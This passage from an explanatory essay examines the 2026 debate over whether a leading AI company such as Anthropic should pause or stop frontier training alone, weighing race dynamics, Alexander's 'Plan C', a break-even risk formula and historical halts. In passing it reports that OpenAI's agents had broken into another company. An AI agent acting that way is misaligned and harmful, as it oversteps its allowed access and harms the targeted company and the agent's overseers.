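Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more welcoming. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction, but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes international coordination is probably necessary, and he criticises Amodei for saying little about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that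 Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If Lifland is right about the years required, a 90-day wait is far too short unless a government keeps extending it and China accepts something similar.

The opposite objection is that Anthropic is helping companies that care less about safety catch up. Anthropic itself argued this in February when it dropped its promise to pause, and the argument applies to some of the new steps much more than to others. Suppose Anthropic is 60 days ahead of a rival that moves at the same pace but never waits, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A 14-day wait would set Anthropic back about five days per generation, so the rival would need about 13 generations to catch up. With a 60-day wait, Anthropic would lose 20 days per generation, and the rival would catch up after three.

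Anthropic can therefore accept the 14-day wait because it barely slows the company down, which is also why Häggström finds it inadequate. The 60-day version would slow the company much more, so it makes commercial sense that Amodei prefers to have that one imposed by law. The training delay falls between the two. Anthropic gives up weeks that a close American rival could use, but most of the lead over China remains.

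A national law would remove the disadvantage against American rivals but not the one against Chinese developers. Amodei would compensate with tighter controls on exports to China. These could preserve more of the American lead during a slowdown but might make Beijing less willing to accept its own wait. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

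## November and December 2026: the dispute over stopping alone

Anthropic accepted a two-week wait on its own but wanted a law before accepting a longer one, because rivals that didn't wait would catch up. In the same month, people who mostly agree about the dangers of AI argued over whether a leading company should take the much bigger step of stopping work on more capable models, regardless of what others do. Outsiders need to trust a company much less if it has already stopped than if it only promises to, so the main objection to stopping alone is that it would achieve little or make things worse.

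Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, started the argument with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under this definition, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it, and its employees should resign, including those who work on safety. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on. Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

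Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over the rest. Just before AI becomes dangerously superhuman, they pause together and use the lead to make one system as safe as they can. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA would take the careful companies out of the race, leaving nobody to carry out Plan C if Plan A fails.

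Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even Plan C. He also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

### Who leads after the careful company stops

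Anthropic warned in June that a lone slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, explains how that could happen. Safety often takes time and money, for instance when a company monitors training more closely or delays a model that looks risky. A company can accept these delays and expenses more easily if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone towards riskier choices.

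This argument is strongest when the leader has a long lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. That would be a serious problem for Plan C, because a few weeks is very little time to make a superhuman system safe. It would also mean that Anthropic would give up less by stopping than Decker's argument suggests, though it would fall behind almost at once.

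Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of a rival that moves at the same speed, and then stops for good. The world gains two months in which its most advanced AI does not improve. Once the rival draws level, progress continues at its old speed, but with a less careful company in front. The gain is larger if the rival had been copying the leader's methods, because it now has to find its own.

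Whether two months are worth having a less careful company in the lead depends on how much the leader's care reduces the risk. Amodei thinks care matters enormously, because the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. People who favour stopping reply that care would make little difference if alignment turns out to be either easy or nearly impossible. They argue that any company could do it if it's easy, since even a careless one doesn't want to lose control of its own AI, and that even the careful company will fail if it's nearly impossible.

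The reply is right about the two extremes, where alignment is either very easy or almost hopeless. But a careful leader could make a great difference if alignment is hard and still possible with enough effort. A careless company may also have every reason to want control of its AI and still cut corners under pressure. So the reply doesn't remove the objection, though it does show that a careful company's lead matters less to someone who expects one of the extremes.

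### Money, staff and influence

A company that stopped would also lose some of its influence over what happens next. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its customers would gradually switch to better ones, and officials might stop asking its opinion.

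Influence is only worth protecting if the company uses it. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic lobbied against mandatory safety policies and mostly failed to support SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. Amodei's call in November for a law that could block training is evidence that Anthropic now uses its influence differently, at least in public. Critics can still fairly ask what the influence has to achieve, and by when, to justify the acceleration needed to maintain it.

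A pause might also frighten investors away from AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on rising investment, which would be hard to restart once momentum was lost, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy offers this as a reason not to pause, but if one company's halt could cause an AI winter, its rivals would have to slow down too, and stopping alone would achieve a great deal. Opponents therefore can't consistently argue both that a lone halt would change nothing and that it would stop the whole industry.

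Individual staff face a similar problem. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Yair Halberstadt (2026) argues that because many excellent engineers want to work at the leading companies, someone who turns down an alignment job will probably lose it to an equally good engineer who cares less about extinction. He thinks they would do better to take the job, announce in advance what would make them leave, and resign with others if it happens.

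This argument is fairly convincing for one engineer among thousands, but less so for a company. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and no equally good substitute is ready to take Anthropic's place. Even for staff, the argument works best for people whose absence would hardly slow the company. If many of the few hundred people most critical to the leading models left together, their employers would struggle to replace them.

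### Access to the best models

Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, which is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. A company that stopped for years would be studying models that no longer resembled the dangerous ones. It would also lack newer models to help with its safety research.

But a company that stops training still has its existing models. For the first few months, it would be studying systems about as capable as anyone's, with more people and chips to do it. The disadvantage grows later, as rivals release models with abilities its own models lack. Safety research is therefore a strong reason against stopping permanently, but a much weaker one against stopping for three months.

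People also disagree about how much more capable the models should become before researchers stop. Some want to wait until AI can do much of the alignment research itself, because each month of a pause would then achieve far more. Others doubt that the work AI does well is the work that limits progress on alignment. Epoch AI's test, in which models struggled to invent a new training method, gives this doubt some support, although alignment research also includes many routine experiments that agents can already do.

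### A warning that costs the company something

AI companies have warned for years that their products could be extremely dangerous. Many people think these warnings are advertising, but Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that they clearly are not. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

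Alexander may well be right about the motives, but he had to write the essay because the warnings had done little to persuade some readers. The public hears that AI might kill everyone and sees the company that says so selling more of it. The best argument for stopping as well as raising awareness is that if Anthropic stopped, at great expense, the theory that its warnings were only advertising would be much harder to believe.

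Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a small test of stopping alone. Trent recounts that Coxon left with a warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared within days. In the same week, Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the researchers' warnings and a series of incidents had moved the risks of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

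Coxon's resignation probably helped to get attention, but it came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Trent was not persuaded and treated the whole sequence as marketing. Nate Soares (2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and that Coxon almost immediately rejected that description.

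People could also misread a halt, suspecting that a company that stopped while its rivals continued had run out of money or ideas. Stopping while clearly ahead and publishing specific evidence of what had gone wrong would help prevent this. If the company stopped over a vague fear and restarted three months later having found nothing, people would probably take its next warning less seriously.

### Whether anyone would respond

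Some readers of Anthropic's essay in June had already proposed a milder version of stopping alone. Anthropic would suspend its capabilities work for perhaps three months, move everyone to safety work, let outsiders check that it had done so, and ask the other companies to do the same. Supporters hoped that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind and give politicians a reason to act. Sceptics thought that it was very unlikely to lead to a global pause and that Anthropic could only do it once, so it should wait until more people at other companies were worried.

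By the autumn, more of them were, as the employees' open letter showed. But Martin thought competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. President Trump opposed robust regulation. If a large American company stopped training and said it feared for everyone's lives, he might change his mind, or he might help its competitors replace it.

China is harder to predict. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* cites Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable" as a sign that China may take security more seriously than the United States. That could make its leaders more willing to pause, but a government can want secure, controllable AI and still want to build it first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause early and then negotiate, which would be one way to find out whether China is willing to pause. Under this proposal, the United States would resume only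 if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Supporters sometimes describe a lone pause as a stopgap until an international one is ready. In a discussion of the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, an opponent objected that calling a lone pause a stopgap does not bring about a global one, and asked whether the lone pause would be worse than nothing if the global one never came. The question matters because efforts to get a global pause may be more likely to fail than succeed.

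### What earlier halts can show

A few scientists and companies have held back before others did. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep quiet about results that pointed towards a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's effort failed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and the project went on without him. He didn't tell his colleagues the real reason he left, so his case shows what stopping can do when it doesn't raise awareness.

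In the most encouraging example, from biology, one scientist's restraint grew into a worldwide pause. In 1971, after other scientists objected, the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria. Three years later he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombined DNA. Almost all of them did, and attendees of a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for starting again.

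Pausing was easier for the biologists because few laboratories could do the experiments, public agencies paid for most of them, and no trillion-dollar company depended on doing them right away. The biologists also needed to delay only a narrow set of experiments while they worked out safety rules that looked achievable. An AI developer would be asking its competitors to stop their main work, with no agreement on how long it would take to make that work safe.

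When AI companies have held back, they have mostly held back releases. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. By August, outside researchers had published a similar model, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which could find large numbers of serious security flaws, as Goldstein describes. That decision drew far more attention from governments than GPT-2 had, probably because officials could understand exactly what the danger was. Neither company stopped training more capable models.

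The pauses of August 2026 stopped some training, but OpenAI and Anthropic each restarted within weeks and neither asked the other to stay stopped. So nobody has tried the full proposal, in which a leading AI company halts its capabilities research and publicly asks the rest to follow. In the earlier cases others sometimes followed, but those cases are too few, and too different from AI, to give a useful estimate of the chance that other AI companies would.

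### When stopping alone reduces the risk

The arguments so far can be put into one calculation. Let p be the chance that a company's halt leads to a wider slowdown. If it does, the risk of catastrophe falls by b. If nobody responds, the risk rises by c, because a less careful company takes the lead. Then:

expected change in risk = (1 − p) × c − p × b

Stopping reduces the expected risk when this is negative, which happens when:

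p > c / (b + c)

The table shows this calculation for two people with different views, using invented numbers. The first, like Amodei, thinks a careful leader makes AI much safer. The second thinks racing is very dangerous whoever leads.

| | A careful leader matters a lot | Racing is dangerous whoever leads |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the careful company stays in the race | 10% | 40% |
| Risk if it stops and nobody responds | 25% | 42% |
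| Risk if it stops and a wider slowdown follows | 5% | 10% |
| c, the harm if nobody responds | 15 points | 2 points |
| b, the benefit if others respond | 5 points | 30 points |
| Chance of a response needed to break even | 75% | About 6% |

Suppose both people think that a halt has a 20% chance of causing a wider slowdown. Stopping then raises the expected risk by 11 percentage points by the first person's numbers and lowers it by 4.4 points by the second person's. They would disagree about stopping at any shared estimate between about 6% and 75%, so arguing about how Altman or Beijing would react can't settle the matter between them.

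They disagree more deeply about how much a careful company can do to make AI safe during a race. Someone who thinks it can do a lot will expect a large loss if that company drops out and only a modest further gain from slowing everyone down, while someone who thinks it can do little will expect the reverse. If the first person changed only c, to 2 points, the break-even chance would fall from 75% to about 29%. If they changed only b, to 30 points, it would fall to 33%.

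For people between these extremes, the chance of a response matters much more. If c and b are both 10 points, the break-even chance is 50%, so a good reason to expect 60% instead of 40% would change the answer.

The harm c might even be zero or negative. Mowshowitz argues that a company that advances capabilities uses up time the world needs. If the leader has been speeding up the whole field, and the company that replaces it is only slightly less careful, the time gained by stopping could be worth more than keeping the more careful leader. Stopping would then reduce the risk even if nobody responded. But the two-month example shows that the gain in time may be small when rivals are close behind.

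The formula counts only the risk of catastrophe, not what the world loses if good AI arrives later. wolajacy thinks that a pause now might prevent superintelligence from ever being developed, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of stopping too much are minuscule compared with those of stopping too little. She also thinks that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people probably wouldn't wait an extremely long time to restart development.

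If someone considers the harm from a wider slowdown as bad as d points of extra risk, b shrinks to b − d. With d at 5 points, the first person in the table would never want to stop alone, because the harm would cancel the slowdown's whole benefit. The second person's break-even chance would rise only from about 6% to about 7%. Grace's argument is stronger for a pause of a year or two than for the several decades that some supporters think necessary, because people alive today would miss much more of what AI might do for medicine during a pause that long.

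### Halts with a deadline or a condition

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company stops its capabilities work and invites others to join. If they don't, it starts training again. The company moves people to alignment research and products, so nobody has to lose their job.

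A deadline for ending the halt makes c smaller, because the company gives up only part of its lead. Suppose a temporary halt does a fifth of the harm of a permanent one if nobody responds, and p falls from 20% to 15% because rivals can wait for the halt to end instead of joining it. The first person in the table would then expect the risk to rise by 1.8 points instead of 11, and the second would still expect it to fall by 4.2 points, compared with 4.4 for a permanent halt.

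That result depends on rivals not simply waiting for the halt to end. If knowing the end date cut the chance of a response to 10%, the second person would expect a gain of only 2.6 points. With a one-month lead, the company would also fall behind during a three-month halt. It might do better to stop for a few weeks first and extend the halt if others showed interest.

Alternatively, a company could promise to stop only once its rivals agree to stop as well, which is close to what Anthropic offered in June. Irving argues that getting companies to agree to this is not necessarily easier, even though it seems safer. A company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether enough others had met the condition, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Stopping first avoids this problem initially because the company can define the halt in terms of its own teams and projects.

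The same difficulty returns when the halt is due to end. Suppose OpenAI says it has stopped large training runs but continues small experiments, while xAI says nothing. Anthropic would have to decide whether that counts as joining. But it would already have stopped, so any uncertainty would lengthen a pause instead of preventing one from starting. Anthropic should say beforehand who has to respond, what they have to stop, and who will judge whether they have done so. Otherwise it will be tempted to find that nobody has done enough.

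A company could also stop the research that makes AI better at building AI and keep serving its customers. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter points out that a pause in training would leave existing chatbots running. The company would keep its revenue for a while and could use chips from cancelled experiments to serve more people. This answers much of the financial objection, at least until competitors' models become clearly better.

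The effect of a halt depends heavily on what the company stops. Irving leaves open whether it should stop only frontier training runs or small-scale capabilities research as well. Lifland's group modeled Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, during which research continued, and estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but the estimate is consistent with the other evidence on automated research. If researchers and their agents keep finding better methods, a later training run makes up most of the lost time.

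A halt meant to slow AI down therefore has to cover the research, which is the part rivals can least easily check from outside. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the halt only if they saw how the company divides its chips and staff between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped METR's check of its computing power.

### Building it because others would

All of this assumes that a company should do whatever leads to the lowest risk. Some people think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody worse would otherwise build it. Philosophers call this kind of rule deontological, meaning that it is based on the act itself and not only its results. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist but thinks that building such a thing breaks the rule anyway. In his view, a company should stop unless it has a very good reason to continue.

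Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Plan C contradicts *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, an earlier essay by Alexander that Buterin admires. The essay distinguishes weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Buterin objects that any group that believes it is good can decide to win the race first and be careful later. He equates the plan with the openly nationalistic argument that America should build powerful AI first because Americans are the good guys.

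The history of the industry supports Buterin here. OpenAI's founders worried about what Google might do with advanced AI. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later started xAI and presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company added a competitor to a race that its founders said they feared. This history is good evidence against trusting the next group that offers the same reason for joining. It doesn't show that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped now, since the other companies already exist.

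Alexander answered that he had asked for a mutual pause from the start, and that his second choice was for the most careful companies to pause together. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. Ben Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander hates war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He wants nuclear disarmament but would not ask one country to give up its weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He dislikes Twitter but thinks bad people would dominate it if honest people left.

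These comparisons leave out an important part of the worry about superintelligence, which is that a well-meaning developer might lose control of it. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine by accident, and a nuclear weapon does not usually go off because its owner has made it more powerful. Pace therefore offers other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels prepare to overthrow the government, and a second group prepares to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest its members too.

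Pace's comparison includes the danger that Alexander's omit, but it also includes a government able to arrest both groups. Such a government could stop every AI developer at once, which is the outcome Alexander wants most. The comparison doesn't cover what the second group should do if no government acts and the cartels are about to win. In that case the risk estimates matter again, unless one thinks that joining is wrong whatever the result.

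Soares thinks Anthropic is failing to live up to its own ideals. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's proposal for a law that could block training counts in Anthropic's favour. However, he also says in the same essay that stopping AI development is undesirable, which counts against Anthropic because an agreement to stop would be one of the most direct ways to end the race.
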